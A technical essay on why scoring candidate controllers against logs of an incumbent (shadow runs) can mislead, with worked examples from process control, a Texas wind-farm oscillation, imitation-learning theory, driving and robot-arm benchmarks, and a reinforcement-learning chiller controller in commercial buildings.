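A value of 1 means the other loop makes no difference. A negative value means closing the other loop reverses the direction of a heater's or valve's effect, so engineers avoid such pairings. Åström and Hägglund suggest that compensating for the coupling can improve control significantly when λ is outside the range 0.67 to 1.5. Skogestad and Postlethwaite regard values of 5 to 10 or more as a sign that a plant is fundamentally hard to control. The oven's value is 2.78, so a factory might well run it with two separate controllers for years.

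Making the candidate more aggressive does not solve the problem in every plant. In one of Åström and Hägglund's examples, λ is −1, and loop 1 works well as long as the other loop is disconnected. As the gain k₂ of the other loop rises, the steady-state gain of loop 1 falls as (1 − k₂)/(1 + k₂) and becomes negative above k₂ = 1. A controller with integral action on loop 1 would then push its output the wrong way. An aggressive candidate on one loop can therefore ruin the other loop in that plant, whereas in the oven a gentle candidate can do so.

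The derivation uses steady-state gains and assumes that the other loops hold their outputs exactly. With integral action, even a very gentle controller does this in the long run. But the stability of loop 1 depends on whether loop 2 responds within a minute, and a slow integral controller on zone 2 barely changes its output in that time. On that timescale, the gain of heater 1 is close to 1.0, although the steady-state calculation gives 0.36.

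Skogestad and Postlethwaite therefore calculate the array at each frequency and consider the values near the upper limit of the loops' speed range the most important. Their example is a pressurized vessel that separates oil and gas offshore. At steady state the relative gain for the obvious pairing is exactly 1, which would suggest no two-way interaction. For variations with a period of about ten minutes it is roughly 0.25, and the opposite pairing is probably better.

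### Wind turbines in Texas, 2009

In a well-documented case on the power grid, wind turbine controllers caused an oscillation through a shared plant. The controllers were conventional and did not use AI. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, gives the official account in *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation* (2011). Adams, Carter and Huang (2012), of the Texas grid operator ERCOT, also describe the event.

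Long transmission lines often have series capacitors, which let the lines carry more power. A capacitor and the line's inductance form a circuit that resonates, typically at 10 to 50 cycles a second. In October 2009 a wire failed on a 345-kilovolt line in Texas, and the protection disconnected that line as intended. This left two wind farms, with about 300 turbines and a capacity of 485 megawatts, connected to the grid only through an 80-mile line with series capacitors.

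Within 200 milliseconds, oscillations between the turbines' controls and the capacitors had grown large enough to damage turbines. The voltage reached nearly twice its rated value before equipment bypassed the capacitors, 1.5 seconds after the line trip. Protective circuits at the wind farms failed, and more transmission equipment tripped. Later studies found that the turbines' power electronics had contributed negative damping, meaning they added to the oscillation instead of absorbing it.

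The turbines' controllers oscillated against the electrical resonance of the line, not against a second set of controllers, but the case still resembles the oven. Nobody had changed the controllers that night, but the loss of one line had changed the plant around them. A steady-state relative gain would not have revealed a resonance at tens of cycles a second. A shadow run of a new turbine controller would also have missed the danger, because a controller that only reads the voltage neither feeds nor damps an oscillation.

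Similar events have happened at other times. ESIG (2025), an association of power-system engineers, lists one in Minnesota in 2007, when a 100-megawatt wind farm was accidentally left on a line with series capacitors. ERCOT's *South Texas SSR* (2018) lists later events on 24 August and 27 September, when turbines tripped, and on 27 October, when the oscillations died away and the turbines stayed connected.

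### Setpoints that change before the loops settle

A supervisory controller can assume a setpoint has been reached only if the loop below has had time to reach it. Åström and Murray note that any stable system behaves like a fixed gain if its inputs change slowly enough. Many supervisory designs rely on this, but their designers often don't check how slowly the inputs must change.

Suppose a candidate controller must raise a water temperature from 60 °C to 70 °C. Every three minutes it reads the temperature and adds the difference between 70 °C and the reading to the setpoint. If the PID loop settles within three minutes, a single move to 70 °C is enough. But if the loop has a time constant of ten minutes, the temperature covers only 26% of its remaining distance to the setpoint before the next move. Successive readings are then 62.6, 66.4, 70.2, 72.9 and 74.2 °C, and the setpoint reaches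 81 °C before the candidate lowers it. For a controller that treats the plant as a fixed gain, Åström and Murray advise a response time longer than the plant's average residence time, which is ten minutes here, but the candidate sizes each move to remove the whole error in three.

In a shadow run with resetting, every line of the log would show 60 °C measured and 70 °C proposed, whether the loop was fast or slow. As with the reactor, setpoint changes by the incumbent would help, because an engineer could see from them how quickly the PID loops follow and compare that with the candidate's interval.

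Reading the plant at intervals adds an average delay of half the interval, according to Åström and Hägglund, so a controller that reads every three minutes acts on information that is 90 seconds old on average. Many commercial systems add a delay of several more whole intervals because of the order in which they read, compute and write.

Reading the plant at intervals can also make a fast oscillation look like a slow one, an effect called aliasing. If a PID loop swings with a period of 200 seconds and the supervisor reads it every 180 seconds, the readings show a swing with a period of 30 minutes. If a candidate had caused the fast swing by moving setpoints too abruptly, it would then be trying to correct a slow swing that doesn't exist.

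### Limits, overrides and operators

A shadow log shows whether a proposed setpoint falls outside a fixed range, but many other limits depend on what the plant does afterwards. For example, a rate limit might let a setpoint rise by only 1 °C a step. If a candidate proposes a rise of 10 °C, the setpoint takes ten steps to get there. If the candidate keeps increasing its request during those steps, it winds up just as it would against a closed valve.

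*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, by Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), describes such an arrangement in the heating network of a research factory. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, here in a simulation. The network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity, along with a boiler and two heat stores. The learned controller switches the units and the larger store on and off and chooses among preset operating levels.

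The learned controller's commands overwrite the default rules on a programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs the equipment. The local control on that computer still starts the pumps, sequences the valves and regulates temperatures. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer store goes outside 45 to 85 °C in production hours, a fallback restores the default rules until it is back in range, and then the learned controller resumes.

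In a shadow run, the candidate's actions can't trigger this fallback, because the temperature it responds to results from the incumbent's actions. The run also doesn't show what happens after the candidate resumes control. The candidate might immediately drive the store out of range again, and the two controllers might alternate indefinitely. Lademann and colleagues report no such cycling, but it is possible wherever a fallback hands control back automatically.

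The plant's behavior also depends on its operators, who may switch off a controller or correct it by hand if they don't recognize what it is doing. Lademann and colleagues warn that even a learned controller that performs well can lose operators' acceptance if its patterns differ greatly from the familiar rules, though they did not measure this. During a shadow run, operators see the equipment behave as it always has, so they have no reason to intervene.

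### The heating network in simulation and in operation

The learned controller in Darmstadt acts every 180 seconds. Lademann and colleagues chose this interval to keep simulations fast and the control problem simple. They acknowledge that nobody analysed whether it is short enough to capture the relevant dynamics.

The training simulation was more thorough than most. It included the supervisory rules and local control logic as well as the boilers and stores, so the simulated controller worked through the same interface as the real one. Local control logic is hard to simulate because manufacturers often don't disclose how their controllers work. The researchers also calibrated the simulation with plant data. Over a two-day check, its totals were within 6% of the measured electrical energy and 5% of the measured gas. However, several calibrated values were at the limits of their permitted ranges,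 which suggests that the model or the measurements still contained errors.

Lademann and colleagues then compare the old rules with the learned controller over 90 simulated days and three days on the plant:

| | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Plant, rules | Plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
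| Energy efficiency, % | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| System wear, as running time in hours (longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut operating costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature. On the plant, its operating costs were about 4% higher than under the rules, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. It ran without breaking down, and its emissions were slightly lower.

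The small differences in this table mean little, because three days is a short trial and the plant started from different temperatures under each controller. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. Under the old rules, it was 1.1 °C in both the simulation and the plant. Under the learned controller, it was 0.9 °C in the simulation but 3.5 °C in the plant, so a model that looked accurate under the old rules was wrong by a factor of nearly four under the learned controller. The simulated efficiency, however, was close for the learned controller and five percentage points off for the rules. Lademann and colleagues take the results as evidence of the limits of simulated dynamics, but don't trace the shortfall to a particular part of the model.

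The learned controller followed the same strategy in both settings. It kept the larger heat store permanently active, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. The simulation therefore predicted the controller's behaviour fairly well but got the water temperature wrong. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* publishes the simulated and measured runs, with monitoring data at one-minute intervals, so other researchers can look for the cause of the temperature error.

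Lademann and colleagues do not report a shadow run of this controller, and the results of one would have been hard to interpret. The controller's inputs include whether each unit is on and how long a heat and power unit has been running, and a built-in rule stops it from switching such a unit off within three hours of starting. In a shadow run, those running times would result from the incumbent controller's decisions. If the candidate proposed switching a unit off and the incumbent left it on, the candidate's next input would still show the unit running, and it might keep proposing the same switch for hours. The number of proposed switches would therefore not reliably show how often the candidate would start and stop the machines if it were in control.

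## Driving and robot policies: agreement with logged actions against results in operation

Plants rarely provide a fair test of shadow runs, because owners seldom connect a controller that did badly in its shadow run. Driving and robotics researchers have far more evidence. They have scored dozens of learned controllers on recorded data and then let the same controllers drive a simulated car or move a robot arm, where a crash does little harm.

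Most of these controllers, or policies, are trained by imitation learning to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, either a human or a conventional program. The expert corresponds to the incumbent controller in a shadow run. Action agreement should suit imitators especially well as a measure, because their job is to do what the expert does. If it predicts even their results poorly, it is unlikely to do better for a candidate meant to improve on the incumbent.

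### From a small error to a large one

Suppose a human driver on a straight road halves the car's distance from the centre of the lane each second. A learned policy does the same, but a small steering error also moves the car 2 cm to the right each second. Starting from the centre, the car is 2, 3 and 3.5 cm off after one, two and three seconds. The offset levels off at 4 cm, which no passenger would notice.

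A second policy has the same 2 cm error at the centre of the lane, but its error grows by 0.6 cm for every centimetre of offset. This is because the human driver was almost always near the centre, so the training data contain few images from anywhere else. Each error moves the car farther from the positions common in those data, which makes the next error larger. If the offset is x, the next one is 0.5x + 0.6x + 2, or 1.1x + 2. The successive offsets are 2, 4.2, 6.6, 9.3 and 12.2 cm, and after 20 seconds the car is 1.15 m from the centre.

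Both policies are wrong by the same 2 cm on a recording of the human driver. Researchers call the growth of such an error in operation compounding error, and it results from distribution shift, the change in the state distribution when a new policy takes over. With the two reactors, the engineer knew the candidate's rule but not the plant. Here the car and the road are ordinary and the policy causes the problem, so an engineer could find it beforehand by giving the policy images taken 10 cm off centre.

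Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the loss from such errors that grows with the square of the task's length. A simple version of the argument counts each of the task's T steps as right or wrong. The loss at a step is 0 if the system is on the expert's course and at most 1 if it isn't. The policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step on the expert's own states.

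1. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert. The probability that the first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most ε.
2. That mistake can spoil all the steps that follow, at a cost of at most T.
3. Adding this up over T possible steps gives an expected cost of at most T × ε × T, or εT².

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10 lost steps. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the policy would lose εT, or 0.1, steps on average. The bound is loose, since a mistake at step 60, for example, can spoil only 41 steps. But a policy that errs independently at this rate on each step and never recovers would still lose 4.9 steps on average, almost 50 times the 0.1 above.

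The learned controller in the Darmstadt heating network acts 480 times a day. At the same error rate, it would make about one mistake every two days when compared with a log of the incumbent's actions. If it were running the network and never recovered from a mistake before the end of the day, it would spend on average about 99 of the 480 steps off course.

If the policy always recovers, and each mistake puts it off course for at most B steps in total, the bound becomes BεT, which grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than to its square. With B = 5, the bound is 0.5 for the 100-step task. The first driving policy recovers in this sense, because the driver's correction outweighs the error and the offset stays at 4 cm however long the journey lasts.

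A recording of a good expert contains few mistakes and therefore few recoveries, so neither the training data nor a shadow log is likely to show whether the policy can recover. Ross and Bagnell addressed this by training the policy over several episodes of interaction, during which control passes gradually from the expert to the policy.

### Actions on a continuous scale

A learned policy will almost never output exactly the same valve position as the expert, so counting right and wrong actions does not work as it does for chess moves. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example of a learner that fits a function to within 1/n after n samples but almost never matches it exactly. If every mismatch counts as an error, the error rate ε is 1 and the εT² bound is useless. Rounding the actions to a grid makes counting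 possible again, but the rounding error can compound.

Their main theorem concerns control problems that look harmless because the plant is stable, both by itself and under the expert, and both the plant and the expert respond smoothly. A learner receives only the expert's recorded data and must return a smooth policy, either deterministic or with random noise that doesn't depend on the state. For the worst problem in the family, the error in operation over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's data. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. This growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

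Simchowitz and colleagues constructed this family for their proof, so 1.05 is not an estimate of how fast errors grow in a typical plant. The theorem shows that a stable plant and a close match to the expert are not enough.

The proof uses a pair of plants, as the reactor example did. Each is stable under its own expert and unstable under the other's, and the learner can't tell from the data which plant it has. Unlike Reactor B, which ran away without a controller, both plants are stable when left alone. A policy that does nothing would therefore be safe on either, but it would imitate the expert poorly. A learner that knew the plant's equation could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep that plant stable.

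The paper also contains a reassuring result. If the plant is stable under the learned policy, in the sense that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a fixed factor each step, errors don't compound. The extra cost in operation is then at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the policy's total error on the expert's states. Here ρ is the carry-over from one step to the next, C allows for a temporary increase at the start, and L limits how sharply the policy responds to a change of state. With ρ = 0.9, C = 1 and L = 2, the multiplier is 40 whether the run lasts a hundred steps or a hundred thousand. So action agreement can support a guarantee in closed loop, provided that somebody has already established the stability of that loop by other means.

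Simchowitz and colleagues tested several remedies on their difficult system. A network trained in the usual way to minimize squared error accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise from random numbers in stages, did better, and better still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time without reading the state in between, a practice called action chunking. Random inputs and no inputs both gave larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate because the plant was stable, and both ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

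Chunking helps here because the policy has fewer chances to respond to its own errors. On a plant like reactor B, though, the temperature would run away during the chunk. For unstable plants, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case, unless the recordings are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual course. With such data and an expert that keeps the plant stable, even simple imitation works, including on unstable plants.

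### Copying the previous action

A policy that receives past actions among its inputs can score well by repeating them. Suppose the incumbent controller in a heating network changes its boiler setpoint four times a day, and the shadow log records a line every five minutes. A rule that always proposes the previous setpoint matches 284 of the day's 288 lines, or 98.6%. It is wrong only once per change, because its next input contains the incumbent's new setpoint. If the rule controls the boiler, the previous setpoint is its own, so the setpoint never changes.

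A driving policy can fail in the same way at a traffic light if it keeps the brake on whenever the brake was on a tenth of a second earlier. In a recording, the human driver releases the brake, and the policy's input shows this a moment later. In operation, no human releases the brake, so the policy keeps it on.

*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) cites studies from 2019 and 2020 that describe this copycat behaviour in imitation learners. Even when the past action isn't an explicit input, other measurements can reveal it, such as a car's speed and acceleration. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) cites an earlier study in which a small network received only such measurements and no information about the road, yet matched the best methods of its time on a widely used set of driving recordings.

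Industrial controllers often need the current setpoint or the equipment's running status as inputs, so removing them may not be possible. An engineer can calculate how well a rule that only copies the current setpoint or status would have scored on the same log. If that rule scores 98.6%, a candidate's 98% agreement shows very little. Log entries where the incumbent changed its action are more informative, though there may be only a few each day.

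### Forty-five driving models in a simulator

In the first large comparison of models' scores on logged data with their actual driving, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) used networks that are primitive by present standards. They trained 45 models to steer a car from camera images in CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic. The expert was a program with access to the exact map and the positions of all other road users. The models controlled only the steering, while the expert controlled the throttle and brake.

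The researchers measured each model's steering error on recorded drives and then had it attempt 25 trips. They concentrated on a town and weather absent from the training data. The correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squared error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in success.

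The researchers calculated that figure after discarding the half of the models with the worse log scores. Narrowing the range this way usually lowers a correlation, but the comparison is the right one for an owner, who would also have rejected the obviously bad candidates.

The recorded data made a large difference:

| Recordings used to measure steering error | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
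| Forward camera, expert driving normally | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, with noise added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Three cameras, with two turned 30 degrees to the sides | 0.77 |

The noise pushed the car off course, so the recordings included the expert's recoveries. The side cameras provided views like those from a car pointing the wrong way. Both changes tested the models in states that they reached when driving but the expert seldom reached in normal driving. Plant engineers would call the steering noise excitation, and a log without it was the least informative of the three.

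Codevilla and colleagues also tried other ways of scoring the forward-camera recordings. The average absolute error reached a correlation of 0.61, and a score based only on whether a model steered left, right or straight when the expert did reached 0.65. Weighting errors by speed or adding them up over several steps brought no further improvement. In comparisons between models that differed in one training choice, the model with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 cases, while measuring errors relative to the size of the expert's steering identified the best driver in 10.

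Models with similar scores on logged data could drive very differently. In the unfamiliar town, two models had the same squared error of 0.0066, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other completed 14. The researchers examined another such pair in detail and found that plots of their steering commands looked much alike, and that both often departed from the expert's. One model crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A large error during one short turn hardly affects an average over hours of driving.

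The team could not repeat the driving trials on real roads, but tests of three models on real dashboard video showed that overall accuracy can hide poor performance in turns. The best model predicted the driver's action correctly 83% of the time overall and 51% of the time in turns. The worst was correct 78% of the time overall and 32% of the time in turns. The two models therefore differed by only 5 percentage points overall, but by 19 in turns.

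### Testing a driving plan by its consequences

More recent driving tests mostly evaluate planners, which choose the car's path for the next few seconds. The traditional score, displacement error, is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, so it is a form of action agreement. Newer scores come from simulating the plan and checking whether the car would hit something, leave the road or fail to make progress.

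Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, combine this kind of scoring with starting positions that the human driver never occupied. The test has two stages:

1. The planner receives a real recorded scene and plans four seconds of driving. A simple model of the car's motion follows the plan, while the surrounding vehicles respond according to a fixed rule.
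2. The planner then plans again from several other positions around the place the human had reached after those four seconds. These lie up to 2 m to either side and at various distances along the road. The researchers rendered the camera images for them before the test, so they can use the same images for every planner.

A second-stage result counts for more if its starting position is close to where the first plan ended. The final score is the product of the scores from both stages.

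Across 83 planners, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with results in nuPlan, a closed-loop driving simulator. Scoring a single plan from the recorded position gave 0.83, and displacement error, which measures how far a plan is from the human's path, had almost no correlation. So most of the improvement came from scoring a plan's consequences instead of its resemblance to the human's path, and the displaced starting positions added a smaller amount. The test needs about 13 runs of the planner per scene, and the closed-loop simulation needs 80.

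Cao and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar positions affected a planner trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on real recorded scenes and 61.0 on rendered copies of them, so rendering alone lowered the score only slightly. From the displaced positions, its score fell to 44.2. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to distribution shift, though some of it may arise because starting 2 m off the path makes it harder for any driver to drive well.

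The test also penalizes planners that rely on the car's recent motion. On a set of difficult scenes, a network that used only the car's motion history scored 14.1, while the best planner, which had exact information about its surroundings, scored 56.6.

Cao and colleagues don't claim that their score predicts how a real car would perform. They compare two simulations that check for many of the same faults, which probably raises the correlation. Applying the idea to a plant would also require a model that predicts the result of a proposed action. Unlike a car's motion over four seconds, a plant's response is often hard to calculate, and the reactor example showed that it may be impossible to determine from a shadow log.

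The most favourable figure for open-loop scores comes from Wang and colleagues at Bosch. They collected published results for NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans in recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive, in which a planner drives 220 short routes in CARLA. NAVSIM's main score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score, so the planners ranked in nearly the same order on both tests. Displacement error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with driving scores across seven planners. A perfect measure would have given −1, because lower error should mean better driving.

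The rank correlation of 0.90 is based on eight planners, and its rough 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.98. It is high in large part because the three weakest planners came last in the same order on both tests. Among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores, which are the ones a buyer would choose between, the rank correlation is 0.6. Repeated runs of the same planner on Bench2Drive can differ by about five points, which is more than the gap between some planners ranked next to each other.

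The planner SafeDrive fell furthest, from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and Wang and colleagues argue that its caution led to penalties for slow driving. Their own data make this doubtful, and the cause of the drop remains unknown. Two planners that overtook it in the ranking had made less progress than it on NAVSIM, and the version of the driving score used in the comparison reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it.

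Two other explanations for the remaining gap also apply to plants. The first is that small deviations can add up over a long drive, as when a slightly slow car misses a green light and falls behind schedule. Wang and colleagues call this the snowball effect and propose it as a possible mechanism, but they haven't tested it. The second is that the other cars on NAVSIM repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does, even if it cuts in front of them. Similarly, a plant's log records only how equipment and operators responded to the incumbent controller.

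Open-loop scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as models of the same type received more data and computing power, but that this relationship did not hold between different types. A plant team that has run one version of its candidate controller in closed loop therefore has some basis for judging the next version from a log, but a team comparing products from two vendors has much less.

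### A robot policy that looked robust

Malili studied policies for simulated robot arms that pick up and place objects. The policies were trained on 200 human demonstrations per task, with random noise added to the measured position of the object. They learned to discount the noisy reading because the human operator always steered the arm towards the object, so the arm's own position indicated roughly where the object was.

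A policy combines these two sources. When the position reading changes, the policy's estimate moves by only a fraction of that change,

α = V/(V + s²),

where s is the typical size of the noise in the reading and V is the variance of the error in the estimate based on the arm. For diffusion policies that picked up a can, the error in that estimate was about 6.9 mm. With 12 mm of noise, α is 47.6/(47.6 + 144), or 0.25. If somebody shifts the reading by 10 mm while the arm stays in a recorded position, the policy's estimate moves by just 2.5 mm. In an open-loop test this looks like good protection against a faulty sensor.

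In operation the policy moves the arm, so the arm's position depends on the policy's earlier estimates. If the reading is wrong by 10 mm throughout, the arm moves part of the way towards the false position. Its new position seems to confirm the reading, so the next estimate moves further in the same direction. Of the 24 policies trained on noisy readings, 15 passed the study's checks for a fair comparison, and all 15 followed the error by more than α. Eight met the criterion for following it fully. The mechanism resembles the copied-action problem, since the policy uses a result of its own past actions as if it were independent evidence.

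The protection was also costly. These are the success rates of the diffusion policies on the can task, measured with perfect readings:

| Noise in training, mm | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 88% |
| 12 | 65% |
| 24 | 22% |

More training noise lowered α, so the diffusion policies that looked most robust in open loop were the most fragile in closed loop. Across 16 diffusion policies on two tasks, the rank correlation between α and success was 0.93, a relationship Malili noticed after seeing the results. For a simpler type of network, the correlation was only 0.34.

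Malili then tested it as a prediction, with new diffusion policies trained at 9 and 18 mm of noise. Before any of these policies moved an arm, Malili recorded predicted success rates of 76.0% and 40.2%. The measured rates were 75.8% and 37.5%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

This forecast from an open-loop measurement is impressive, but it depended on closed-loop results from earlier policies. Malili had already run policies of the same type on the same task at four noise levels and drawn a curve through their success rates. The new policies lay between points on that curve. Without the curve, an engineer would have predicted the opposite relationship, because low sensitivity to a faulty reading sounds like an advantage. Measuring α may not have been necessary, since a curve based on the training noise alone predicted 74.7% and 39.7%, about as accurately.

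### A controller gain calculated from recordings

*Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, which the first section mentioned as a case where a shadow-mode number remained accurate in closed loop, makes a different kind of prediction. The policy tells a robot arm where to move, and a lower-level controller pulls the arm there. The method calculates how stiff that pull should be, as a multiple of the standard stiffness.

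The method first fits a simple model of the arm's motion to the demonstrations. The policy then receives recorded observations, and the model estimates the effort and energy that the policy's proposed actions would require. The method compares these estimates with limits based on the 90th percentile of the demonstrations. If the proposed actions exceed a limit, the method finds the factor by which they would have to shrink and multiplies the stiffness by the square of that factor. A factor of 0.68, for example, gives a stiffness of 0.46 times the standard setting.

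The researchers calculated the stiffness a second time from actions that the policy took while controlling a simulated arm:

| Group of simulated tasks | Stiffness from recordings | Stiffness from closed loop | Success with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.699 | 0.646 | 89.0%, 89.7% |
| Object | 0.461 | 0.460 | 86.4%, 86.3% |
| Spatial | 0.531 | 0.546 | 88.3%, 88.1% |

The largest difference is 0.053. Such close agreement is plausible for several reasons. Each calculation covers a short sequence of actions and then restarts from a recorded state, so errors have little time to compound. The result is one number that summarizes many sequences, and an unusual sequence hardly affects it. The method restricts the shrinking factor to a set range, which tends to bring two estimates closer together. The policies also stayed close to the demonstrated states, as the first section noted.

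The success rates barely differ between the two columns, so a modest error in the stiffness would have done little harm. The same might be true of a conservative limit on setpoint changes in a plant. The reactor's gain was different, because the same value could suit one reactor and destabilize the other.

The researchers used the recordings to calculate a stiffness setting for the arm, but this did not show how well the arm would work. To find out, they ran trials on a real robot, with ten attempts at each of four tasks. The diffusion policy succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at the standard stiffness and in 29 of 40 at the calculated one. They also tried an older method that bases the stiffness on how much the demonstrations vary and ignores the policy's own actions. It made the arm softer too, but success fell to 3 of 40. The researchers had calculated both settings without moving the robot,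 and they needed the trials to learn that the older method's setting was harmful.

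## Chiller plants in two commercial buildings

A cooling failure in a large building affects everybody inside it, so most learned controllers for building cooling have run only in simulation. DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems, ran theirs at two real sites. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings at both. It also describes what the models failed to learn from the incumbent controller's records, which are the same kind of data that a shadow run collects.

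### The plant and its controllers

A chiller works like a large refrigerator. It takes heat out of a loop of chilled water, which cools the building's air, and passes that heat to a second loop of condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water to cooling towers outside, where evaporation carries the heat away. In cold weather, some plants can use free cooling, which means cooling the chilled water without running the chillers' compressors.

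The existing controller was a set of fixed rules, called the Sequence of Operations, that determined which equipment ran and at what setpoints. The partners had tuned these rules while preparing the sites for the trial, so the AI was compared with a better controller than the one in an average plant.

The candidate, BCOOLER, grew out of the system that cools Google's data centres. DeepMind gave that system direct control after operators complained that carrying out its recommendations by hand took too much effort. BCOOLER acts every five minutes. It reads 50 measurements, which the researchers selected from 176, and has about a minute to choose values for 12 actions. These are the actions at one of the sites:

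| Equipment | What BCOOLER sets |
|---|---|
| Chillers | Water temperature for each of three chillers (40–52°F), number running |
| Free cooling | Water temperature (42–52°F), number of chillers in this mode |
| Cooling towers | Water temperature (40–100°F), number running |
| Condenser water pumps | Flow (700–5,400 gallons a minute), number running |
| Chilled water pumps | Pressure difference (12.5–20 psi), number running |

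BCOOLER also had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. An action constraint might cap one chiller's setpoint at 42°F, and software can enforce it with certainty. A measurement constraint might require a water temperature to stay below 45°F for the next few minutes. BCOOLER had to predict whether an action would satisfy that kind of constraint, because the result depends on how the plant responds.

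Ten neural networks make the predictions. Given the current measurements and a proposed set of actions, each network forecasts the plant's energy use and the 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER then works through four steps:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of actions that satisfy the action constraints.
2. It discards those that the networks expect to break a measurement constraint, with a larger safety margin where the ten networks disagree.
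3. It usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement.
4. In 5% of steps, or about 14 times a day, it instead tries a combination that looks promising but about which the networks disagree.

The team retrained the networks every day on the latest data. The procedure depends on how well the networks predict the effects of actions the plant is not currently taking.

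### A model that ignored the actions

The team had no accurate simulator of the plants, so the networks first learned from less than a year of records from when the rules controlled the plants. The rules respond to the same conditions in the same way, and many of the actions kept the same value throughout the records. When the researchers varied the actions in a trained model's input, its predictions often didn't change. The model had learned to forecast from the measurements alone, yet its prediction error was low.

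In a hypothetical plant, each extra degree on the chilled water setpoint cuts power use by 8 kW, and unpredictable variation has a typical size of 10 kW. The rules hold the setpoint at 44°F for 98 of every 100 readings and at 45°F for the other two. On these readings, the typical error is 10 kW for a model that includes the setpoint's effect and 10.06 kW for one that ignores it, a difference too small for a reviewer to notice. But a candidate controller may choose any setpoint from 40 to 52°F. Across that range, the model that ignores the setpoint predicts no change in power, while actual power use falls by 96 kW.

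An action that varies can be just as uninformative if it always follows the load. If the rules start a second pump whenever the load passes 400 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kW of cooling), a model can predict the plant's power from the load alone. Apart from a jump at the threshold, nothing in the records distinguishes the pump's own consumption from the effect of the higher load, as with the two parameters in the reactor's log.

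Luo and colleagues write that this insensitivity strongly affected BCOOLER's performance. This is plausible because BCOOLER ranks 100,000 combinations by their predicted energy use, and if the predictions are nearly identical, the ranking depends on accidents of training. A longer shadow run would not have exposed the fault through prediction error, because the incumbent would have kept repeating the actions that made the error low.

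Researchers have since found similar behaviour in models of heated buildings. *BuilDyn* (2026) trained one model on simulated data from a building that an ordinary feedback controller held at 22 °C, and another on data with deliberate ramps in the heating. The first model scored 76% on a measure of how correctly it predicted the response to a change in heating power, and the second scored 96%. A general model trained on many controlled buildings scored 54%, although it also differed in design.

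*Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (2026) used 131 days of records from a house in Trondheim, Norway, where the heat pump ran under its own controller throughout. The researchers used two forecasting models to predict the indoor temperature if the heat pump's water setpoint were shifted up or down by 6 °C. With only a short stretch of past data, the forecasts barely changed. With a longer stretch they did change, but nobody can tell whether the changes were correct, because the house never ran with the shifted setpoints.

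### Changing one action at a time

Since prediction error had not revealed the problem, Luo and colleagues built tests that directly measure a model's response to actions. Engineers wrote down relationships they expected from experience, for example that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. The team then looked in the plant's records for the size of each effect. In hours with similar outdoor conditions, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at about 800 tons.

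Each test starts from a recorded moment and changes a single action in the model's input. In one test, the chillers have a setpoint of 42°F, and the model predicts how energy use would change if that setpoint were half a degree higher or lower. The team compares the predicted change with the expected one. An early model failed immediately because changing the action did not affect its predictions.

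The team eventually had too many tests to inspect by eye, so they combined them into one score. For every test, they divided the gap between the predicted and expected change by a typical size for that relationship, then averaged the results, so a lower score is better. Suppose the engineers expect a change to save 4 kW and the typical size is 8 kW. A model that predicts a 3 kW saving scores 0.125 on that test, one that predicts no change scores 0.5, and one that predicts a 4 kW increase scores 1. The combined score became the main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

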